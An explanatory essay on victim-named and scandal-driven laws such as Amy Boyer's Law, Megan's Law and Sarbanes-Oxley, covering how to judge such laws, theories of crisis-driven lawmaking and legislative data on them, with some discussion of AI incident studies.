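# Victim-Named and Scandal-Driven Laws and the Quality of Technology Regulation

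## What victim-named and scandal-driven laws are, and how to judge their quality

A victim-named law carries the name of a person who suffered the harm it is meant to prevent. American examples include Megan's Law, on telling communities about sex offenders who live nearby, and the Brady Act, on background checks for handgun buyers. A scandal-driven law is one that legislators passed after a widely reported harm or scandal, whether or not it is named after anyone. Many laws are both. In recent years legislatures in the United States and Latin America have passed such laws about chatbots, the sharing of sexual images without consent, and deepfakes. Deepfakes are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Supporters see these laws as a way to get some good out of a terrible event, while critics call them hasty and badly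 targeted. A useful first example is an early American attempt to regulate the online sale of personal data, which seems successful until one checks what happened to it later.

### Amy Boyer's Law

In July 1999 Liam Youens, a young New Hampshire man obsessed with his former high school classmate Amy Boyer, contacted Docusearch, a company that sold personal information over the internet. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, Youens first paid $20 for Boyer's date of birth but got the birth dates of several other women with the same name. He then gave the company Boyer's home address, and the same day paid $45 for her social security number, which Americans need for taxes, work and credit. The rest of this account comes from *The Amy Boyer Case*, a history by EPIC, a privacy organisation that filed a brief in the later lawsuit. Docusearch took the number from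 a credit agency's records. For another $109 it sold Youens the address of Boyer's workplace, which a subcontractor had learned by phoning Boyer and pretending to have an insurance refund to send. On October 15, 1999, Youens drove to the workplace, shot Boyer dead as she left, and then killed himself.

Seven months later Senators Judd Gregg and Christopher Dodd introduced Amy Boyer's Law, which the Congressional Record (2000) prints in full. It would have banned publicly displaying a person's social security number without their consent, and obtaining a number in order to find someone and hurt them. Gregg later put a version into a large spending bill that had been revised after the credit industry objected to the original, according to the Congressional Quarterly reporter Marlin (2000) in *"Amy Boyer law" yanked from appropriations bill*.

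The version in U.S. Congress' *106th Congress Public Law 553* was stricter than the May bill in some respects, adding criminal offences and a ban on selling the numbers to the general public. But it also widened the exceptions. In May they had mostly protected the "use" of a number. In the final text they protected its "display, sale, or use", and they covered any "professional or commercial user" who needed the number to look up other information in the normal course of business and did not pass it to the general public. The final text also exempted numbers that appear in public records. The Register (2000) concluded that data merchants, banks and private detectives could go on trading the numbers among themselves.

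Boyer's family turned against the measure. "I don't want Amy's name on something that means nothing," her stepfather, Tim Remsburg, told Marlin. Representative Darlene Hooley told the House in October that the family had asked for Amy's name to be removed, and argued that the measure shielded the sellers of the numbers. She also complained that it did nothing to restrict buying them (Hooley (2000), in *Conference Report on H.R. 4942, District of Columbia Appropriations Act, 2000*). That overstates the case, since the text did forbid buying a number with intent to injure. Consumer groups, congressional Democrats and the White House also opposed the measure, and Republican leaders gave up on it, according to National Journal's *Industry Gains Tech Workers; Internet Privacy Unresolved* (2000).

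By then both chambers had already passed the spending bill that contained it, so Congress undid the provision with a second bill. President Clinton signed both bills on December 21, 2000. His statement on the first, *Statement on Signing the Departments of Commerce, Justice, State, the Judiciary* (Clinton, 2000), welcomed the coming removal of a provision whose privacy safeguards were not adequate. He issued a separate *Statement on Signing the Consolidated Appropriations Act, FY 2001* for the second. Section 213 of that act, in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 106–554—Appendix D*, repeals Amy Boyer's Law retroactively to the moment of enactment. The law never took effect, and even without the repeal, its bans would not have applied to anything that happened before December 2002.

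### Which laws count

Writers have no settled term for victim-named laws. Fanarraga (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, prefers "apostrophe laws" and notes that others write of "victims' laws" or "tombstone laws"; "memorial laws" is also in use. Under Fanarraga's definition, the law must bear the name of an individual who suffered a harm, and it must address that harm and aim to prevent it in future. The second requirement excludes acts that name post offices after people, and the 2019 defence authorisation act, which Congress named after Senator John McCain, because none of them is meant to prevent something that happened to the person in the title.

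The harm need not be a crime, and the victim need not have died. James Brady survived the shooting that led to the Brady Act. The Danny Keysar Child Product Safety Notification Act commemorates a 16-month-old whose portable crib collapsed at a childcare facility, five years after it was recalled. Another act in Fanarraga's collection, on childhood cancer research, is named after a congresswoman's daughter who died of the disease. That law is victim-named but does not seem to be scandal-driven.

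The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, on corporate accounting, is scandal-driven but not victim-named. It followed the frauds at Enron and WorldCom and is named after its two sponsors. Amy Boyer's Law would belong in both groups if it had survived. The distinction matters because a victim's name may help a bill pass or make it awkward to vote against, while a scandal may hurry the drafting. How these effects arise and how many such laws exist are separate questions from whether a given law is any good.

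### Four tests of quality

"Good law" is too vague a standard to check, but a law can be judged by four narrower tests. Three cover the law itself and how officials use it, namely its targeting, breadth and enforcement. The fourth is whether the harm it addresses has decreased. A law can pass one test and fail another, and each test needs different evidence.

A well-targeted law covers the most common forms of the harm that prompted it. Judging this requires the facts of the original case, data on how the harm usually happens, and the text of the statute. The facts of the original case often get too little attention. Hooley and the National Journal both said that Boyer's killer, Youens, bought a social security number and used it to find the victim. But according to EPIC, Youens found Boyer's workplace through the deceptive phone call, and according to the court, Youens supplied Boyer's home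 address before buying the number. Even a perfect ban on selling social security numbers would not have prevented the $109 sale. Gregg's measure therefore did not quite fit the murder even when it was introduced, and later exceptions widened the gap. The ban on obtaining a number with intent to injure did cover what Youens had done, but an extra charge would do little to deter someone planning a murder and a suicide.

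An overbroad law reaches much conduct or speech that is lawful or harmless. The evidence for overbreadth is the wording of the prohibition and its exceptions, court rulings that strike the law down or narrow it, and prosecutions of people whom nobody had in mind when the bill passed. Amy Boyer's Law has no rulings or prosecutions, so the only evidence is its text and what critics wrote about it. Harper (2000), in *Privacilla Assesses Amy Boyer's Law*, warned that a ban on displaying Social Security numbers would catch the website hosted in Boyer's own memory. The text partly supports this worry. It required the individual's consent, which a dead person cannot give, and it had exceptions for businesses, the police and public records but no general exception for memorials or journalism. A law can be both too narrow and overbroad, and this one was too weak against data brokers and possibly too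 strict for a grieving family's web page.

A poorly enforced law is one that officials seldom investigate, prosecute or act on, relative to how often the harm occurs. Ten convictions a year would be many for a harm with twenty victims a year but few for one with twenty thousand. Enforcement is therefore difficult to judge, because it requires an independent estimate of how common the harm is as well as data on complaints, charges, convictions and fines. A symbolic law signals concern but lacks the money, powers or duties to change anything. Fanarraga gives the example of an act that sets an objective but allocates no funding for it.

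Amy Boyer's Law had decent enforcement tools on paper. An injured person could sue for at least $2,500, or $10,000 if the seller had broken the law wilfully and made money from it. The Commissioner of Social Security could fine a violator up to $5,000 for each violation, or up to $50,000 for a general business practice. The section provided no money to look for violations. The law has no enforcement record because it was never in force, and anyone comparing enforcement across laws has to distinguish it from laws that were in force but that prosecutors ignored.

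Most people care about whether the harm fell, but this is the hardest test to apply. It requires measuring the harm the same way before and after the law, and having some idea of what would have happened without the law. Amy Boyer's Law is an easy case, because a repealed provision cannot have prevented anything. If stalkers did become less able to buy such data after 2000, something else must have been the cause.

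One candidate is the lawsuit that Boyer's mother brought against Docusearch. EPIC reports that in February 2003 the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that data brokers and private investigators can be liable for harm caused by selling personal information. Privacy International's *New Hampshire Supreme Court rules information brokers liable for harms* credits the ruling with making investigators regulate themselves more carefully. The same sentence mentions that lying to a bank to get information became a federal crime, but EPIC traces that ban to a 1999 act, so the ruling cannot have caused it. Even careful organisations conflate separate events in this way. A change in how an industry behaves also does not show that stalking fell.

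### Difference-in-differences

Studies of whether a law reduced a harm often rely on a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in places that adopted the law with the change over the same period in places that did not. Suppose the harm stands at 100 cases a year in two states. One passes a law, and its cases fall to 80. The other does nothing, and its cases fall to 85. Looking only at the first state, one would say the law prevented 20 cases. But the second state had a fall of 15 without any law, so the estimated effect is

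(100 − 80) − (100 − 85) = 20 − 15 = 5.

Of the 20 cases that disappeared, the method attributes 15 to changes that happened everywhere and 5 to the law. Whether those 5 reflect a real effect depends on how much the number of cases normally varies from year to year. With only one state with the law and one without, the difference could easily be chance, which is why researchers prefer to compare many states over many years.

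The method assumes that without the law, cases in the two states would have changed by the same amount. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can observe it directly, so they usually check it by looking at the years before the law. If cases in the two states had been moving together for a decade, the assumption is plausible but not certain. If they had been drifting apart, the 5 may only be a continuation of that drift.

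The method also needs a place without the law for comparison. A federal statute such as Amy Boyer's Law would have applied to the whole country at once, leaving no such place. State laws are easier to evaluate because some states adopt them while others wait, but cases can also fall in the states that wait. National news of a murder may make people everywhere more careful, and websites that change their practices to satisfy one state often change them for everyone. When websites do this, the law can reduce cases in the comparison states too, and the estimate of its effect would then be too small.

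### Why these laws are hard to evaluate

One difficulty is choosing which laws to study. Fanarraga collects 47 enacted federal laws and notes that earlier research mostly focused on the best-known victim-named laws. These selections suit research on how such laws come about, but they are a poor basis for judging whether the laws are worse than others. That comparison would also need failed bills and unnamed bills on the same subject.

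In the Boyer case, the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 106-996* describes such a bill, the Social Security Number Privacy and Identity Theft Prevention Act of 2000, which was before the same Congress and named no victim. Its opening provisions restricted the sale of Social Security numbers by government agencies and closed off public access to the numbers they held, gaps that the public-records exception in Amy Boyer's Law left open. On that point the unnamed bill was better targeted. A bill with the same title was before the House again in 2007 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Social Security Number Privacy and Identity Theft Prevention Act of 2007*), and in 2014 the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Number* still found no single federal law that comprehensively regulated the collection and confidentiality of the numbers. One pair of bills can't prove a general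 rule, but this pair suggests that a study of enacted, famous laws would miss the most useful comparison. A researcher who worked only from Public Law 106-553 would even have counted Amy Boyer's Law as a law that passed.

Timing causes a different problem, because legislators tend to act just after a spike in attention, and often after a spike in the harm itself. Hooley said that the move to outlaw the sale of social security numbers gained momentum when Boyer was killed. At the same time, such publicity leads the police to take complaints more seriously, companies to review their practices, and possible victims to take precautions. An evaluator who sees an improvement after the law therefore has trouble separating the law's effect from that of the publicity.

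A spike in the harm also tends to subside by itself. Suppose a state normally has 80 cases a year, has 100 in one terrible year, passes a law, and goes back to 80. A neighbouring state has 80 cases throughout. The difference-in-differences estimate is (100 − 80) − (80 − 80) = 20 cases prevented, even though the law had no effect. Data from more of the earlier years would expose the mistake, because the terrible year would stand out. Many new technology laws have no such data, because nobody was counting the harm before the scandal.

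Finally, most counts of a harm include only the cases that are reported. Reports may rise after a law passes because there is more harm, or because victims now know the conduct is illegal and trust someone to act. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents a year and victims report one in ten, which gives 100 reports. If a good law cuts the incidents to 800 and raises the share reported to one in five, the police will record 160 reports. The harm has fallen by a fifth, but the official figure has risen by 60 per cent. Conversely, if victims stop reporting because nobody acts on their complaints, a useless law will appear to have worked.

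Surveys of the general population avoid much of this problem because they include victims who never went to the police. Counting outcomes that are almost always recorded, such as homicides, also avoids much of it. For private harms such as the sharing of intimate images, police figures are often the only ones available. A change in those figures is weak evidence in either direction unless other evidence shows how many victims are reporting.

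## Theories of why laws passed after scandals turn out well or badly

Amy Boyer's Law fits a common suspicion that legislatures write laws badly when they are shocked. Several theories try to explain why they would, while rival theories hold that a shock is often the only thing that gets a neglected problem dealt with. Both sides mostly agree that a harm gets wide coverage, the public demands action and politicians then take up a proposal. They disagree about how that pressure affects the proposal.

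### How alarm spreads

Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Someone who has just read about a kidnapping, for instance, will think kidnappings are more common than they seemed before. This mistake might not matter much to lawmakers if everyone made it separately, but Kuran and Sunstein describe two ways in which people pass it on to each other.

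In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt the beliefs that others seem to hold. This is reasonable for each person, since nobody has time to study every danger, but each new believer looks like further evidence to the next person without adding any facts. In a reputational cascade, people go along to win approval or avoid blame. A legislator who privately thinks a child safety bill is useless may praise it because opposing it looks callous. The two processes reinforce each other, since uninformed people hear only one side when doubters stay silent. Kuran and Sunstein call the combination an availability cascade and say that a striking event usually sets it off. They list the enforcement of Megan's Law among many social changes that show such cascades at work.

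The theory also explains how a law might outlast the evidence for it. Once a policy is in place and everyone talks as if the danger were real, a lone doubter who speaks up becomes unpopular and changes nothing. Younger people then learn the accepted view. Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a chemical waste site near Niagara Falls. They say scientists found the alleged health hazards essentially unfounded, yet the public still feared abandoned waste dumps two decades later.

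Kuran and Sunstein point to the uneven cost of American safety rules as a sign of the damage cascades do. Rules on steering columns and space heaters cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while some rules on carcinogens cost well over $10 million. This is weak evidence for cascades. The public may dread cancer more than car crashes, which Kuran and Sunstein accept as a legitimate reason to spend more on preventing it. They also cite a sceptical discussion of the cost data.

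Kuran and Sunstein's theory does not imply that laws passed after a scandal are generally bad. The same facts can produce panic or complacency depending on what people hear first, and a cascade can make a risk seem smaller or larger than it is. If people treat women who report rape as liars, fewer women report it, and rape then seems rarer than it is. Kuran and Sunstein say that a rush to act need not be a problem when the scandal exposes a major neglected risk and the measure deals with it. So in their theory, a law's quality depends on how common the harm is and whether the law would reduce it, both of which a legislature could check.

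### Laws that reassure

The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that much legislation works mainly as reassurance. In his account, the general public is large and unorganised, and loses interest once a statute seems to have dealt with its worry. Organised groups keep watching and get what they want in the details of the law and in how officials apply them. Amy Boyer's Law fits this account closely, because the public would have got a law with the victim's name and a set of bans, while the credit industry got exceptions.

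For criminal law, the criminologist Timothy Griffin and the psychologist Monica Miller coined a sharper term, "crime control theater". They argue in a 2008 abstract, reproduced in Mungowitz End's *Crime Control Theater* (2008), that intense interest in child abductions sustains a myth about how common they are, and that this has often led to "memorial" legislation after sensational cases. Their main example is the AMBER Alert system, which asks the public for tips about abducted children. In *Social Psychological Influences on the Popularity of Amber Alerts*, Sicafuse and Miller (2010) connect the system's popularity to a tendency to reach for simple solutions to complex problems.

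The law review article *Fear, Hype, and Stereotypes* notes that relatives commit the vast majority of child abductions, but public discussion focuses on strangers. It adds that parents wrongly assume the government has the problem under control. A law modelled on a memorable case can therefore miss more common ones, even if it works perfectly in the cases it was designed for.

Critics can easily dismiss a law as "symbolic", though, and the charge is hard to disprove if they can apply the word to any law they think useless. Few scholars have tested the charge, but the legal scholar Roberta Romano has.

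### Romano's case against Sarbanes–Oxley

*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) focuses on four of the many provisions in the act, which was passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. One requires the board committee that oversees a company's audit to consist entirely of independent directors. Another bars auditors from selling many other services, such as designing financial information systems, to the companies they audit. The other two ban company loans to executives and require executives to certify the accounts.

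Romano's first complaint is that most of these proposals predated the Enron scandal. Congress had looked at auditors selling other services in the 1970s. In 2000, Arthur Levitt, then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, tried to stop the practice and had to settle for a partial ban. The scandal let advocates present their existing proposals as ways to prevent another Enron, whether or not the proposals had much to do with the company's collapse. Romano's most extreme example is a separate campaign finance law, which had stalled before the scandal and passed after it, although nobody had alleged that Enron's political donations caused its bankruptcy.

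The second complaint is that Congress ignored available research. Romano collected sixteen studies of independent audit committees. Ten found that complete independence brought no improvement, one gave inconsistent results, and five found a benefit, though Romano considers three of those five methodologically unreliable. Most studies of auditors' other services found no damage to audit quality. Yet only five of the 63 witnesses in seventeen hearings mentioned any data on that question, and legislators did not follow up. The Senate added the ban on executive loans through a floor amendment, without debate.

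Romano argues that the four provisions were not merely symbolic. Legislators seeking symbolic credit for them would have boasted about them, but most of the attention in the debate went elsewhere. Half of the legislators who took part highlighted longer criminal sentences, and many discussed a new regulator for accountants. Of the four provisions, only the restriction on auditors' services drew comparable attention, which Romano attributes to the earlier fight over it. A merely symbolic law should also be cheap, but in a survey by a financial officers' association, companies with revenue above $5 billion expected to spend $2.9 million each on outside help with the act's rules on internal controls, and those with revenue below $25 million expected to spend $222,200. Relative to revenue, the small companies' expected spending was about fifteen times as high, although only ten of them answered.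 Romano concludes that the provisions were an expensive mistake.

The studies behind this argument compared companies that had chosen independent committees with companies that had not, which weakens it. Romano notes that well-run companies may be more likely to choose such committees, which would exaggerate the benefit. But troubled companies might also adopt them to reassure investors, which would hide a benefit. Either way, the studies provide little evidence about what happens when every company must have one.

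Romano also describes the act as one of many financial laws passed in bad times. Congress regulated grain futures in 1921 after farm prices collapsed, although the farmers' real problem was an oversupply of grain. The securities laws of the 1930s followed the crash of 1929, and Romano doubts that they were worth their cost either. But Congress passed those laws after several years of Senate hearings, so haste can't fully explain the flaws Romano sees in laws passed after crises.

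### The case for acting after a shock

The political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book Romano draws on, describes much the same process without the disapproval. Experts and campaigners develop proposals for years while nobody in power pays attention. Then a shift in the national mood, a turnover of elected officials or a dramatic event opens a "policy window", and the advocates attach their proposal to the problem everyone is now discussing. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, calls sudden, harmful events "focusing events" and has studied when governments learn from them. On this view a recycled proposal may be an advantage, because nobody can design good regulation in a fortnight and the advocates have already spent years on theirs.

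The optimists' main argument is that a scandal can overcome organised opposition. A regulation often imposes heavy costs on a few companies, which will fight it, and gives small benefits to millions of people, who will not bother to fight for it. The proposal can then lose for decades regardless of merit, until a scandal discredits its opponents. Kuran and Sunstein concede a version of this when they credit campaigners with breaking insincere resistance to reform. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, traces the pattern back to nineteenth-century mining accidents, which prompted workplace safety rules, and railway accidents, which prompted rules on safety equipment.

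Levitt's campaign to stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audited can support either side. In 2000 the accounting profession had enough allies in Congress to block a full ban. After Enron those allies abandoned it, including Senator Jim Bunning, who had earlier urged Levitt to slow down. Romano thinks the scandal silenced people whose objections would have improved the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An optimist would say it silenced a lobby defending its own income. The speed of the vote doesn't show which reading is right, because that depends on whether the objections were sound.

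A shock may also be too weak to overcome the opposition. Boyer's murder got a bill moving, but the credit industry still won changes to the text. The optimistic theory requires public attention to last through the drafting, which most voters never see.

### The replies to Romano

Romano's article started a long dispute. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, questioned the "received wisdom" about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, accepted that the act was unevenly crafted and that Congress had not vetted it in the usual way, but thought this could not explain how fierce the attacks were. In Brown's view, the act offended scholars who believe that competition between states produces good corporate law. Romano does recommend returning these matters to the states. Brown also thought that corporate governance seemed to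 have improved, but admitted that definitive data on costs and benefits did not yet exist. The legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge took Romano's side and extended the criticism to the Dodd–Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis (Davis 2015).

The best evidence came later, in Coates and Srinivasan's *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), a review of more than 120 papers. Surveys of informed people suggested that the act had improved financial reporting. Its direct costs were substantial and fell disproportionately on smaller companies, as Romano had said, but they declined over time, partly because of changes in how the act was implemented. The D&O Diary's summary of the review, *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), reports that many of the critics' dire predictions had not come true, but that it was hard to show that the act had done more good than harm, since, as with other federal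 laws, there is little to compare it with.

Romano's account of how the law was made has held up better than the gloomier forecasts of its effects. Even Brown, who defends the law, concedes that it was poorly vetted. But it turned out to be tolerable, at least in part because people adjusted it afterwards. A hurried process is therefore a reason to look closely at a law, but it is poor evidence that the law has failed.

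### Crises in other industries

Sarbanes–Oxley is only one case. *Policy Shock*, a 2017 volume edited by Balleisen and three colleagues, compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), notes the common observation that crises spur new regulation. The responses varied. Some governments made cosmetic changes that masked inaction, while others tightened standards, strengthened incentives, required more transparency or reorganised their agencies.

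Wiener (2014), one of the volume's editors, wrote that crises sometimes change policy. They are more likely to do so when they come as a surprise and have an identifiable victim and villain. Wiener also suggested that the same event may seem more scandalous in a safer society, because it stands out. If so, a burst of new laws could be a sign that a harm has become rare. However, the volume's crises are an imperfect guide to victim-named laws. Oil and nuclear power are established industries with expert regulators, and accidents in them lead to investigations, which stalking and fake sexual images usually do not.

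### How rarely an AI harm leads to new rules

All these theories begin with a harm that got attention, but records on AI suggest that most harms lead to no law. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a volunteer-run repository of controversies involving AI and algorithms, and found a change of law or policy in 79 of them, or 7.45%.

To get that figure, the researchers first read the incidents and picked out 671 with a response beyond words, such as a refund or a redesign. They used 200 of these to build a list of ten kinds of response, ranging from public outcry to law or policy change. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to identify which responses appeared in the summary and linked articles for each of the 1,060 incidents, and who had initiated them.

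The 7.45% figure for "law or policy change" includes changes to companies' own policies. It covers both South Korea's ban on possessing or viewing sexually exploitative deepfakes and TikTok's decision to provide its privacy policy in Dutch. Governments or regulators took part in 54 of the 79 cases, about 5% of all incidents, and AI companies took part in 29, with some cases involving both.

The coding also adds uncertainty. Three people checked the model's work on 200 incidents, twenty for each kind of response, and it was right 95% of the time for law and policy change. But such changes are rare, so even a low rate of false reports matters. If the model wrongly reported a change in 2% of the roughly 1,000 incidents that had none, about 20 of the 79 reported changes would be errors, and a test on twenty incidents could easily miss an error rate that low. The model may also have overlooked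 real changes that the articles did not mention.

The sample leans towards famous cases, since AIAAIC relies mainly on news reports. Harms that never made the news probably lead to new laws even less often. But the study misses later laws, because its data stop before December 2024 and legislatures can take years to act. The incidents include a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide, but the American chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026 came too late to count. The study also starts from incidents rather than laws, so even if only one incident in twenty produces a law, most AI laws could still result from scandals.

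Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system drew few or no formal responses. The greatest demand for legislation came after incidents with no known developer or operator, which mostly involved deepfakes. This seems to conflict with Wiener's point about identifiable villains, but it is consistent with the theory of organised opposition, because anonymous makers of fake images have no lobbyists. Richards and colleagues did not test that explanation, and they warn that the database is not a representative sample.

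### What the theories predict

The theories differ enough to be tested against real statutes, as long as the comparison includes ordinary laws, since many of those are also hurried, copied or unfunded.

Pessimists expect scandal-driven laws to pass faster and with less debate, but how quickly a law passed and how much debate it received depend on whether one counts from the scandal or from when its ideas were first discussed. Sarbanes–Oxley became law within eight months of the first House hearing on Enron, but people had been arguing for more than twenty years about whether auditors should sell other services to the companies they audit. Quick passage is most worrying when nobody has examined the proposal before.

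Both camps expect laws passed after scandals to reuse earlier proposals, so finding reused text is only weak evidence for either side. It is more useful to check whether the old proposal fits the new harm. Text copied from another state's law needs the same check, because any gaps in the original are copied too.

The theories are easier to tell apart by whether they predict punitive laws. New crimes and longer sentences are easy to enact and to explain to voters, and Romano cites research finding that Congress raised criminal penalties in most election years from 1982 to 1994. The theory of crime control theater also predicts that legislatures will prefer punishing a villain to supervising an industry or helping victims. That prediction is wrong if legislatures regularly respond to scandals by placing duties on companies.

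Edelman's theory implies that many of these laws will lack money and staff, and Amy Boyer's Law came without an enforcement budget. But Sarbanes–Oxley created a new board to oversee auditors, so it seems to have been more than symbolic.

Finally, pessimists expect little later review. Kuran and Sunstein think that doubters will stay quiet, and Romano (2008), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act at a Crossroads*, adds that laws are hard to undo because the American system has so many points at which someone can block a change. Romano proposes a sunset clause, under which an emergency law expires unless Congress renews it. A law's survival is weak evidence that it works well, because bad laws that are hard to repeal also survive. A better test is whether anyone collects evidence after passage and changes the rules in response. Those changes may never appear in the statute. The costs of Sarbanes–Oxley,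 for example, fell because of how officials applied it.

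## Legislative records and experiments on naming a law after a victim

If alarm makes legislators hasty, laws named after victims should follow soon after the harm and pass quickly. This is easy to check for federal laws because Congress keeps dated records of every bill. Fanarraga did so for 47 victim-named laws from 1990 to 2019, which commemorate 63 people. The list came from a Yale Law School database of statute names, an earlier list by the criminologists Teresa Kulig and Francis Cullen, and web searches. For each law, Fanarraga recorded when the bill was first introduced, who sponsored it, what it did and whether Congress had already seen a similar bill without the name.

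### How fast the laws moved

On average, 4.86 years passed between the harm and the first bill that mentioned the victim. Megan's Law was unusually quick, with Megan Kanka's name appearing in a bill 13 days after her murder. At the other extreme, Emmett Till was murdered in 1955 and Congress named a law after him in 2008. Without Till, the average falls to 3.73 years. Even that probably overstates the usual delay. The standard deviation, which measures spread, is 4.92 years, more than the average. No delay can be shorter than zero, so a few very long ones must be raising the average.

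The 47 named laws took an average of 286 days to become law after the final bill appeared, with a range of 24 to 697 days. The average for all laws of roughly the same period was 213 days. The 73-day gap is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. But all laws are a poor comparison group because they include acts that get little debate, such as those naming post offices. Nobody has yet made the fairer comparison with unnamed laws on crime, drugs and health.

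The time to passage is also measured from the introduction of the version that passed, so it leaves out earlier attempts. Amy Boyer's Law, for example, is listed as introduced in July 2000, two months after its first version, and it counts as enacted despite its immediate repeal. As one case in 47, it barely changes the averages.

These figures are better evidence that such laws are not rushed than that they are carefully examined. A bill can sit in committee for nine months and then pass without anyone examining it. The childhood cancer act named after Caroline Pryce Walker, a congresswoman's daughter, passed by unanimous consent. It authorised money for research, but according to Fanarraga, Congress provided none in 2008 or 2009 and less than expected in 2010.

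Fanarraga takes the long delay as a sign that sponsors deliberately search past years for a victim who suits their bill. Some surely do, but the delay can also have innocent causes, since families need time to organise and trials take time to finish. In 71% of the cases, the victims or their relatives had themselves campaigned for legislation.

### Old bills with new names

Fanarraga found that 26 of the 47 laws (55.32%) had previously failed in Congress as bills with the same or very similar content but no victim's name. Aimee's Law, for example, began in 1998 as the No Second Chances for Murderers, Rapists, or Child Molesters Act. In three cases, the first bill was introduced before the harm that the law commemorates.

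One of the three is the Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act. Haight was 18 when he died of an overdose in 2001, after ordering the painkiller Vicodin online from a doctor he had never met. Representative Klink had introduced an Internet Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act in August 1999. Two more bills with the same name and nearly the same content had followed by 2004, and Senator Sessions introduced a similar one in 2006. Sponsors added Haight's name only after that, and the final version passed in 2008 after several more bills. The act bans supplying controlled drugs online without a valid prescription, and makes larger online pharmacies register and report what they dispense. Although the proposal predated Haight's death, it fitted that harm well, whatever the act's later effects on the online drug trade.

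Laci and Conner's Law fits much less well. Laci Peterson disappeared in December 2002, eight months pregnant with a son she planned to name Conner. Republicans had introduced six bills called the Unborn Victims of Violence Act since 1999, and all had failed. In May 2003, about two weeks after prosecutors charged Peterson's husband with murder, 92 Republicans and five Democrats introduced a version with both names in it, and it became law eleven months later. It makes killing or injuring a fetus during certain federal crimes a separate offence. The federal law would not have changed the Peterson case, because California's own law protecting fetuses had already allowed prosecutors to charge her husband with two counts of murder.

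The third is the Eric Williams Correctional Officer Protection Act. An inmate killed Williams, an officer in a federal prison, in February 2013. About four years earlier, a bill had proposed a pilot programme for pepper spray in prisons. It failed, as did a similar bill in 2011. The Williams Act passed on its first introduction and required the Bureau of Prisons to issue the spray without a pilot. This is the clearest sign in Fanarraga's material that naming a bill after a victim might lead to less cautious legislation, though it is only one case.

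Fanarraga concludes that most of these laws reflect an "exploitative" strategy, in which lawmakers attach a victim's name to a bill they already wanted, to help it pass. The sequence of events is consistent with that. But the lawmakers may still sincerely wish to honour the victim, since a grieving family may approach a legislator who already has a suitable bill.

The larger problem is the missing comparison with failed and unnamed bills. *Do Law Titles Affect Their Favorability and Memorability?* (Sheppard, Moshirnia and Sullivan, 2022) reports that only about one bill in 20 becomes law, so many successful bills without a victim's name must also have failed before. Suppose sponsors refile 500 failed bills, 100 with a victim's name and 400 without, and 5% of each group pass. The name makes no difference, but someone who collected only the five named laws would find that every one had failed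 before it got its name, the same pattern Fanarraga saw.

Some bills named after victims fail. Oklahoma legislators have proposed the Bobbi White Act, which concerns phone use while driving in school zones, in several sessions since 2017. It is named after a teacher killed by a distracted driver, and as of 2021 it had not passed the state senate.

Refiled bills also differ from the originals in more than the name. Sponsors rewrite them, make concessions and wait for a friendlier Congress. When the Unborn Victims of Violence Act first appeared in 1999, a Democrat was president. By the time it came up as Laci and Conner's Law, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, which might explain its passage even if the Petersons' names had no effect.

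### What the laws do and whom they commemorate

The theory of crime control theater predicts that these laws will mostly punish. Fourteen of the 47 (29.78%) changed criminal punishments, and all of them made punishments harsher. Aimee's Law, for instance, makes states pay the costs when a violent offender they paroled commits a crime in another state. Punishment was the most common purpose Fanarraga found, and none of the laws provided for rehabilitation.

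The other 33 laws did something else. Seven directed research or support for health problems, and six dealt with compensation for victims. Another seven, including the Haight Act and Amy Boyer's Law, updated regulations, mainly on drugs and technology. The prediction is therefore right about the direction in which victim-named laws change punishments, but most of these laws have other purposes. It is also not clear that unnamed crime laws are any less harsh.

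Most of the victims commemorated are White. Of the 63 victims in Fanarraga's study, 47 were White and 11 were African American, and all eight laws from the 1990s commemorate White people. Kulig and Cullen (2017) found that 86.3% of 51 state and federal laws honoured White victims. Four people in Fanarraga's study have more than one federal law named after them. All four are White, three were children under ten, and all four families campaigned.

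State laws are more often named after one type of victim than federal laws are. *Memorial Laws* (Leibman, 2009) studied all 43 victim-named laws that state legislatures passed between 1994 and 2005, and found that the typical victim was a White girl under 18. The victims named in federal laws were slightly more often male than female, and their median age was 20. One reason for the difference may be that federal laws cover more kinds of harm. Five of the thirteen federal laws from the 2010s commemorate police officers, a firefighter and others who were harmed at work.

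Counts of victim-named laws vary between studies. Leibman found 43 state laws in eleven years, while Kulig and Cullen found only 51 state and federal laws in 26 years. Kulig and Cullen included only laws named after crime victims, which probably explains some of the gap, but it also seems likely that nobody has a complete list of the state laws. The political patterns also differ between federal and state laws. Republicans were the main sponsors of 66% of the federal victim-named laws, although Democrats sponsored most laws overall. Leibman found that states with liberal-leaning legislatures were more likely to pass such laws.

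The pattern matters because a law modelled on one kind of victim can miss others. But the named victim's race or age does not by itself determine whom the law covers. Ryan Haight was a White teenager, and the prescription rule in the law named after him covers everyone who buys drugs online.

### The identifiable victim effect

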